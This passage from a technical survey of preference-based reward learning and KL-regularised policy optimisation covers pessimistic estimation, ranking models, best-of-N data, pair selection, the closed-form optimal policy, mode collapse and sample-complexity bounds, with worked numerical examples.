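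Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this happens however much data the developer collects. One prompt has four responses, and the true reward depends on two features, with weights −1 and 0.1. Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n records, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. They never see a₄, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if a₂ beats a₃ | Lower confidence bound |
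|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | about 1.5 | −0.9 or less |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1.0 | about 1.4 | −1.0 or less |
| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ measure the second weight precisely. The estimate of the first weight depends on one noisy judgement, which favours a₂ 27% of the time even though a₂'s true reward is lower by 1. When this happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limits allow, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward chooses a₁, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than a₄'s. For large n, the policy's average loss is about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

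Their remedy, *pessimistic* estimation, uses the error bound as a confidence region. For each policy, the developer finds the weights in the region that make it look worst, and then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. For a linear reward this means maximising

estimated reward − (radius of the region) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖,

where φ_π is the policy's average feature vector and v is a reference point, needed because comparisons fix only differences. The subtracted term is large for responses that differ from the reference point in directions the data barely cover.

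Rewards here are measured relative to a₃. If the region contains the true weights, the worst-case values of a₁ and a₂ can't exceed their true rewards, so the pessimistic policy never picks either. The data cover the second feature well, so a₄'s lower bound rises towards 0.1 as n grows. With few records the policy may pick a₃, losing 0.1 in reward, and with enough it picks a₄, although no annotator has judged it.

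The general theorem states that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times the radius of the region times ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π* − v)‖, where π* is the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy does. Errors about other policies are harmless because a policy's pessimistic value is never higher than its true value. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the bound's dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor. In simulations of the four-response case with 10 to 500 records, the ordinary estimate's error in the weighted norm shrank, but the resulting policy didn't improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

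Their policies pick the highest-scoring response, with no KL penalty. They also say the pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural reward model, and suggest that penalties such as InstructGPT's play a similar role by keeping the policy in the region the data cover.

### Rankings of several responses

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of using rankings: splitting each one into pairs, as InstructGPT does, and fitting it as a whole under the *Plackett–Luce model*. In this model, the annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, until all are ranked. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49.

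Both methods converge to the true reward, which supports InstructGPT's practice. Fitting whole rankings is more efficient in large samples, because splitting ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, fitting whole rankings had the smaller error, by a larger margin with nine. The difference is slight with only three responses, as in the running example, where splitting raises the variance of the estimated gaps by 1% to 9%. One ranking of A, B and C, fitted as a whole, carries 80% to 89% as much information about each gap as three separate comparisons, so ranking is worthwhile if it saves the annotator enough time.

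### Margin and connectivity

A developer may only need the reward model to put responses in the right order. Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound for this case that doesn't require a linear reward. A pair stays in the right order whenever the error in its reward difference is smaller than the true difference, which they call the *margin*. *Connectivity*, written λ, measures how well the training comparisons control errors on the test pairs. For two candidate reward functions f and g, it uses the ratio of their average squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs to the variance of f − g over the test responses to each prompt. λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions in the model class. If λ is small, two rewards can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still differ widely at test time.

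When each response has its own reward, λ corresponds to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. In the running example, this eigenvalue is 0.49 if the reference policy generates the pairs and 1 if annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The 0.49 would fall to 0.007 if A's probability under π_ref were 0.001 and B and C kept their 1:2 ratio.

The theorem assumes that the true reward lies in a bounded model class. For any threshold k > 0, with high probability,

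accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the sample grows. The second term bounds the share of test pairs whose error exceeds k.

A wide reward gap makes the order of two responses easy to learn but the size of the gap hard to estimate, so the benefit of large margins is consistent with the finding that wide gaps carry little information. With a gap of 4, the worse response has less than one chance in a million of winning at least half of ten comparisons, so the order is almost certain. The same comparisons provide very little evidence about whether the gap is 3 or 5, and the KL-regularised objective uses the size of the gap as well as its sign.

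Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on their 16 artificial responses. Spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, mostly in small samples and on the closest pairs. They then varied the losing responses from very poor ones ("easy negatives") to very good ones ("hard negatives"). Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

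They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of these, UltraFeedback, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

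SHP beats the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, as expected from its higher connectivity. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and HH-RLHF does no better than PKU-SafeRLHF despite a larger margin and nearly four times the connectivity. Connectivity looks useful for spotting a badly matched dataset but too crude for choosing between similar ones.

### Comparing the best of N with another response

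Many developers build preference data by drawing N responses from a base model, picking the best, and recording it as the winner over some other response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward this teaches. In the simplest version, the loser is a fresh draw from the base model. Winner and loser are then independent, so the learned reward is again the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

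log [P_best-of-N(y|x) / P_base(y|x)].

Suppose F(y) is the probability that a random draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it is strictly worse. Then the best of N draws is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. When the base model in the running example is the reference policy and the picker never errs, this gives the following rewards.

| N | Learned gap, A over B (true gap 1) | Learned gap, B over C (true gap 1) | Share of records that compare B with C |
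|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.09 | 49% |
| 16 | 2.58 | 7.18 | 13% |

(The shares leave out records that pair a response with itself.)

The learned reward always ranks the responses correctly, but the gaps between its scores depend only on N and the base model. The gaps would be the same whether A's true reward were 1.01 or 100, because the picker uses only the order of the true rewards. Changing N therefore changes the effect of a given β, just as a change in the annotators' noise level would.

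In the versions that developers use, the loser is either a random response or the worst one from the same N. The better response then wins every recorded comparison, so an unrestricted model has no finite best fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the fitted gaps within a bounded and convex model class approach those of the corresponding version with independent losers.

A larger N widens the margins roughly in proportion, but it concentrates the data on comparisons with the best responses and leaves few in the middle. The bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially with N, but part of the upper bound doesn't shrink this way, so connectivity need not fall to zero. In synthetic experiments, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few records. From 8,192 records onwards, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. With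 UltraFeedback prompts and responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2,048 records at N = 16 were as good as 8,192 at N = 2, and the smaller N never overtook the larger.

They therefore advise a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck. The advice for scarce labels rests partly on a miscount. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 for N = 16, but they put it at about log₂N, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 records would therefore take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary comparisons. A large N saves labour only if annotators can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

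The gap between two responses also grows faster with N if the base model often produces responses of intermediate quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. This fits the paper's prediction that a safety dataset needs plenty of mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

### Which pairs to collect

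Very hard pairs, whose responses have nearly equal rewards, need many comparisons for little benefit. Ordering two responses with a margin of two standard errors takes about 20 comparisons if the reward gap is 1 and about 1,600 if it is 0.1, and getting the second pair wrong lowers the policy's reward by only 0.1. Hard pairs are worth labelling when the two responses differ in several ways that roughly cancel out in the reward, because their feature difference is then large.

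Very easy pairs also waste labels, and they are sensitive to careless answers. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a reward gap of 1 looks like 0.89 and a gap of 4 looks like 2.65.

Shen and colleagues combine both considerations in one rule, *D-optimal* design, which picks the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. It uses the current reward model to estimate p and the network's last layer for the features. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two classical design rules of this kind performed best and most consistently. The other rules included choosing pairs with predictions nearest 50% and pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Liu and colleagues caution that such methods rely on local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied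 how good these are for deep reward models.

The choice of prompts also matters. Das and colleagues describe 1,000 prompts, where the responses to 999 differ along one feature direction and the responses to the last differ along another. Fifty labels on randomly chosen prompts will probably miss the last prompt, and with at least 90% probability the fitted reward then selects the worse response there, for a loss of 6.9. That is the loss on the worst prompt, and the average over all prompts is under 0.01. Their algorithm instead selects the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. On film reviews with an artificial annotator, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

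That algorithm needs labels to arrive in batches. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) covers the case where the developer must choose all the pairs in advance. Generating responses costs much less than labelling them, so the method generates a large pool for each prompt and labels only selected pairs, weighting errors by how much they would harm the final policy. The paper's designs used labels more efficiently than common selection rules on synthetic data, film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data.

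If the reward model can't represent the true reward, selecting the most informative pairs also changes the reward that training converges to. A developer who selects pairs this way should therefore set aside some labels for a random sample of the pairs the model will have to judge, and measure its accuracy and calibration on that sample.

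## Working out the policy that the KL-regularised objective asks for

For a given reward and β, exactly one policy maximises the KL-regularised objective, provided that the policy can give each response any probability. A short formula describes this policy, the one training moves towards whether or not the reward is accurate.

### The formula and why it gives the maximum

The KL-optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

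π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The proof needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (expected reward under π)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only maximiser, and any other policy falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this result as a lemma.

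*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves with calculus that r − β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for all responses at the optimum. The proof sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one. If this quantity were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

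In the running example at β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for A, 0.3 × e = 0.815 for B and 0.6 for C. Their sum is Z = 2.154, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.362 | 0.439 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.279 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.268 | 0.072 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
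| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻⁸ | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The maximum at β = 1 is log 2.154, or 0.77. The reference policy has a KL divergence of 0.27 from the optimum, so it scores 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50. The policy that always answers A has a divergence of 1.07, so it scores 0.77 − 1.07 = −0.30. Both scores match those calculated directly from the objective at the start.

A real network can't set every probability independently, so it may be unable to represent π*. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the shortfall result still applies, so within any set of policies, the one with the highest objective value has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

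### What a value of β means

π* has the highest expected reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than its own, since a policy with more reward and no more divergence would score higher on the objective. At β = 1, for instance, the maximum expected reward within 0.30 nats of the reference is 1.06. The slope of this maximum with respect to KL divergence is β, so a further 0.01 nats adds about 0.01 of reward at β = 1 and half as much at β = 0.5.

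The same β can have very different effects on different reference policies. Dymetman considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which developers use for mathematics and code. With these rewards, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). Reaching a 90% success rate takes a β of 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate first, estimating the reference policy's rate from samples, and calculating β from the two.

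### Which reward ambiguities change the policy

Comparisons leave parts of the reward undetermined, and the formula shows which of those parts affect training. Here are the KL-optimal policies at β = 1 for five versions of the rewards.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Ambiguity | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | (the true rewards) | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 |
| 12, 11, 10 | Constant added for the prompt | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 |
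| 4, 2, 0 | Scale | 0.660, 0.268, 0.072 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | Same order, different gaps | 0.221, 0.600, 0.179 |
| 2, 1, 3 | No comparison connects C with A or B | 0.054, 0.060, 0.886 |

A constant added to every reward for a prompt multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, so it cancels.

The scale of the rewards does matter, because the optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Doubling the rewards, as in the third row, therefore gives the β = 0.5 policy. A developer can remove this dependence on scale by fixing the KL divergence instead of β. With a target of 0.30 nats, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to β = 1 and rewards of 4, 2 and 0 lead to β = 2, but the policy is the same. This works only if the scale is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If annotators are noisier on some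 prompts than on others, the learned reward gaps on those prompts are too small, and training moves the policy too little there.

Knowing only the order of the rewards isn't enough either. Raising B's reward from 1 to 1.9 leaves the order unchanged but increases B's probability from 38% to 60%. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the resulting policy scores 0.10 below the maximum of the objective.

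The last gap is the most serious. If annotators have compared A with B but neither with C, the ratio of A to B stays at 0.906 whatever reward the model assigns to C, but C's probability can be anything between 0 and 1. A score of 3 for C gives it 89% of the probability and reduces the expected true reward to 0.17, below the reference policy's 0.50.

### What the formula guarantees

A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. If rewards are finite, π* gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. These facts constrain language models little, because the usual output layer gives every token a positive probability, so almost no text is strictly impossible.

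A bound on probability ratios is more useful. If the highest and lowest rewards for a prompt differ by at most R, then

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β),

because Z lies between the smallest and largest of the exponentials. The same bound applies to the total probability of any set of responses. Suppose the reference policy gives dangerous instructions once in a million responses. With R = 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives them at most 7.4 times in a million, even if the reward model scores them highest. At β = 0.1 the upper limit on the ratio is about 485 million, which gives no protection. The bound also needs a real limit on the reward, which a neural reward model doesn't have unless the developer clips its output.

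The formula also guarantees an improvement in the reward being optimised. The reference policy's objective value equals its expected reward, since its KL divergence from itself is zero. The optimal policy scores at least as high on the objective, so its expected reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. In the example at β = 1, the gain is 0.56 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.30.

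### Reading the reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times a likelihood, divided by a normaliser, gives a posterior probability. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference policy as the prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the likelihood supplied by the reward, and the KL-optimal policy as the posterior.

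The derivation assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r/β) can be a probability. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes them all non-positive without changing the optimum. At β = 1 the likelihoods are then 1 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.14 for C. If we draw responses from the reference policy and accept each one with its likelihood as the probability, about 29% are accepted, and the accepted responses follow π* exactly. So for a prompt with few possible responses, a developer could sample from the optimum without training anything.

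In the Bayesian reading, two rounds of training at β = 1, with the first round's policy as the reference for the second, apply the same evidence twice and produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. A developer who keeps resetting the reference policy to the latest model therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the original reference with each round, even if β never changes.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce a range of text. They also distinguish the failure of specifying the wrong posterior from the failure to approximate the right one.

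They concede that their account gives little help in choosing β, and say it doesn't yet explain a pattern that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, in which expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does produce this pattern for optimal policies near the reference, where the gain in reward is approximately √(2V × KL) and V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. In the example V is 0.45, which gives an approximate gain of 0.52 at β = 1, close to the actual 0.56. However, Bai and colleagues tracked a policy during training, and that policy need not pass through the optimum for each β.

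### Why the best policy can lack variety

According to Korbak and colleagues, the KL penalty explains how preference training keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and show that in common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would not preserve the original model's diversity. Researchers have tended to blame poor exploration or the training algorithm for the loss of variety that often occurs in reinforcement learning.

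Their argument compares two responses. Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, leaving

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

A small difference in reward can therefore change probabilities enormously. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. More generally, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that if the gap between the best group of similar responses and the next is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best group. In the running example, any β below about 0.17 gives A a probability of at least 99%.

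Concentrating on A is right if A really is better and users need only one answer, but the learned gaps contain error. An error of 0.23, the standard error after 100 comparisons of A and B, changes their ratio by a factor of 1.3 at β = 1, 10 at β = 0.1 and 10 billion at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, the choice between two similar responses can depend entirely on noise in the data.

When two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero and β has no effect on their relative probability. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, the correct answers make up 23% of the optimal policy's output at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. In both cases, the first correct answer is nine times as common as the second. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered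 model*, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

It's misleading to call this second case a collapse, because the optimum keeps exactly the reference policy's ratio between the correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability, and by that standard the reference policy in this example wasn't diverse either. If training turned a 9:1 ratio into 99:1, the formula for the optimum could not explain the change.

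When rewards differ, β determines which response is most likely. Two responses are equally likely when their reward difference equals β times the difference in their log reference probabilities. In the running example, C is most likely above β = 1.44, B between 1.44 and 0.91, and A below 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues used this rule to predict that the most likely response in a simulation would switch at about β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

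### Changing the reward to keep good answers in play

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, *mode-anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks the good response z with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The added term cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the 9:1 example, the rarer answer gets a bonus of β log 9, which is only 0.022 at β = 0.01.

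Their simplest experiment asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often and still formatted them correctly. The result supports the remedy but doesn't fully support the diagnosis. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the original model, but some settled on 2, and a single fixed optimum can't explain both outcomes. The training process must have caused some of the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation of that kind, in which answers that are already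 common receive larger updates, though its theorem concerns expected reward without a KL penalty.

The second experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts with a learned reward. On a test set scored by a different reward model, MARA scored 1.45, GRPO (a widely used variant of PPO) 1.32, and another standard method 1.28. The evidence on diversity is weaker. MARA averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.24, and MARA scored slightly lower on a measure of variety in meaning. A version with a different penalty averaged 4.62 distinct kinds.

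In the third experiment, a model searched for drug-like molecules with a limited number of reward evaluations. MARA found more molecules above the quality threshold in both tasks, with 6,834 instead of 6,569 in one of them. It didn't clearly widen the range of chemical structures.

MARA's target has two drawbacks. It does not distinguish between rewards above the threshold. If both A and B count as good in the running example, they become equally likely, and at β = 0.1 the expected true reward falls from 2.0 to 1.5. It also equalises probability across individual responses rather than ideas, so an answer with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an answer with only one.

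Matrenok and colleagues study another option, which is to reward the policy if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For rewards of 0 and 1, they prove that the optimum has the usual form with a separate β for each prompt:

β_eff = β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)],

where p* is the success rate of the optimal policy on that prompt. This weakens the penalty on hard prompts and strengthens it on easy ones. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, a prompt on which the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time reaches 24%, compared with 7% under the ordinary objective. A prompt that starts at 50% reaches 61% instead of 88%. But two equally correct answers to the same prompt still keep their original ratio, so this method doesn't solve the 9:1 problem.

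### Reversing the KL divergence

The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the *reverse* KL divergence. The *forward* divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses instead and becomes very large if π almost never produces something that the reference policy often does. Researchers often describe forward KL as the choice that preserves variety. As a penalty on reward maximisation, it leads to a different optimum, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

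π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / [Λ − r(x,y)],

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. (The formula assumes that the reference policy can produce at least one response with the highest reward.)

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.279 | 1.06 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.480 | 0.248 | 0.272 | 1.21 |
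| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻⁸ | 2.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 1.91 |

Forward KL concentrates much more slowly as β falls, but the diversity it retains is not necessarily useful. At β = 0.1, the worst response is as likely as the second best. Comparing the penalties at the same β is also unfair, because β means something different in each. If we lower the reverse penalty's β to about 0.81, its expected reward is also 1.21, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. This policy's entropy, the usual measure of diversity, is slightly higher than the forward-KL policy's (1.06 nats against 1.05). Equally rewarded responses keep their 9:1 ratio under either penalty.

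A second use of forward KL is to keep π* or the filtered model as the target and train the policy to minimise the forward divergence from it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL causes collapse and that this use of forward KL would be the ideal solution, although exact training is intractable. If the policy can represent the target, both directions have the same optimum, so the argument applies only when the policy can't match the target or training stops short of it.

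Dymetman gives a small example of a policy that can't match its target. The responses are sequences of three symbols, each chosen from three options, and a response is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't copy the first symbol to the end unless the middle one matches too. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. Minimising forward KL from the filtered model kept much more variety, but only 39% of the output was correct, compared with about 35% before training.

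The results from real models also show a trade-off. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trained models towards the filtered target with a family of divergences that runs from reverse to forward KL. On theorem proving in the Lean proof language, its method beat earlier ones on coverage, the range of problems a model can solve. In an experiment from *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the output too random.

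Some developers may be using a forward KL penalty without intending to. Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has the correct average value for reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL. Training follows the gradient, so a developer should check which estimator the code uses before using the formula for π* to choose β.

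## How much data a near-optimal policy needs

A learned reward always contains some error, so a policy trained on it differs from the KL-optimal policy π*. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value on the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts, is within ε of the maximum. The gap to the maximum equals β times the policy's average KL divergence from π*, so at β = 0.1 a policy is 0.01-optimal if that divergence is at most 0.1 nats.

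How much data this takes depends on coverage, which most of the theorems measure with one number:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

If π_ref generates the data, every response appears there at least 1/C times as often as π* would produce it. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1 and use η = 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker KL penalty. Halving the rewards in the three-response example to 1, 0.5 and 0 brings them into this range. At η = 10, π* then gives A a probability of 0.98, against 0.1 under π_ref, so C is 9.8. A language model has too many possible responses to compute C by checking each one, but C is at least exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)). If the KL divergence is 10 nats, C is at least 22,000.

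### Why the penalty speeds up learning

π* balances reward against penalty, so moving a little probability from one response to another costs almost nothing, and small errors in the reward move only a little probability.

Take a prompt with two responses that π_ref produces equally often. Suppose the developer has estimated the size of the reward gap, g, correctly but has the sign wrong. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the worse response and loses g. With a penalty, π* gives the better response with probability σ(g/β) and the learned policy gives it with probability σ(−g/β). The shortfall is then

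g × [2σ(g/β) − 1].

| Gap g | Loss without a penalty | Shortfall at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

When the gap g is well below β, the shortfall is about g²/(2β). With n observations of the pair, a developer can easily get the sign of the gap wrong if g is below about 1/√n. The penalty therefore reduces the shortfall from order 1/√n to order 1/(βn). The number of observations needed for a shortfall of ε falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/(βε), or η/ε with η = 1/β.

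The same reasoning covers any number of responses. If the learned reward is r + e, the log-ratio of the learned policy to π* is e/β minus a constant. Expanding the KL divergence to second order gives a shortfall of about

(variance of e under π*) / (2β).

Only the variance matters, because a constant error cancels.

### Data collected in advance

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) turn this into guarantees for a fixed dataset whose responses come from π_ref. In their main theorems, each record holds a prompt, one response and a score, which is a noisy measurement of the response's reward.

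The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most η times the average squared reward error under some policy between π* and the learned one. This bound holds for errors of any size. However, the intermediate policy may often produce responses that are rare in the data, so earlier work required the data to cover every candidate policy.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic reward estimate, which with high probability never exceeds the true reward. Training on it moves probability away from the responses that it underestimates most. The average squared error is then largest under π* itself, so the data need to cover only what π* does. The number of scores that is enough is of order

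η D² log N / ε.

Here N is the number of reward functions in the model class that differ noticeably from one another. D² measures how much two of these functions can differ on π*'s responses when they nearly match on the data. With d linear features, log N grows in proportion to d, and D² is about d when π* is close to π_ref. The bound then grows roughly as d². With 4,096 features, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, it exceeds 10 billion scores.

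They also prove a limit on every method. For any C from 2 to e^(η/4), some problem with coverage number at most C requires a number of scores of order at least

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × C × log N.

At η = 10 and ε = 0.01, η/ε is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the smaller figure applies. With C = 9.8, the limit is 9,800 log N, up to an unknown constant, instead of the 98,000 log N that 1/ε² would give. The upper and lower bounds depend on η and ε in the same way, but they don't match exactly because they use different measures of coverage.

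The fast rate, η/ε, helps only if ε is smaller than β, since otherwise 1/ε² is the smaller term. GX-Chen and colleagues described β = 0.001 as commonly used. With that β and ε = 0.01, η/ε is 100,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the penalty's curvature does not reduce the data needed to reach that accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues extend both results to Bradley–Terry comparisons. For small ε, the lower bound is again of order ηC log N / ε, and their pessimistic method has the same dependence on η and ε. Comparisons seem to need no more data than scores, apart from a constant factor, but this depends on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that range means no response can beat another more than 73.1% of the time. The original three-response example, in which A beats C 88.1% of the time, therefore falls outside the theorem. Halving its rewards would bring them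 into range, but would also change how often annotators prefer each response. Allowing a wider range of rewards would raise the constant.

In simulations with two responses and score feedback, the shortfall fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, as predicted. Poorer coverage increased the shortfall under the KL penalty but not under a chi-squared penalty, for which the bound doesn't depend on C.

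Forward KL also allows the fast rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order 1/ε for learning from scores when the data cover only the optimal policy, improving on the best earlier bound of order 1/ε². The new bound for finite sets of responses grows with C² instead of C, and the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

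### Acting on the current estimate

A developer who can collect labels during training has to decide which responses to show annotators. The standard theoretical advice is *optimism*, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose reward is uncertain, so that the policy tries them. These bonuses are difficult to calculate for a neural network. *Greedy sampling* leaves them out and draws responses from the policy that would be optimal if the current reward estimate were correct.

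In most learning problems, greedy sampling can permanently stop producing the best response after a few unlucky early scores, because it then never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the KL penalty prevents this. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound on probability ratios in the previous section keeps every response within a factor of e^η of its reference probability, so a response can become rarer but never disappears.

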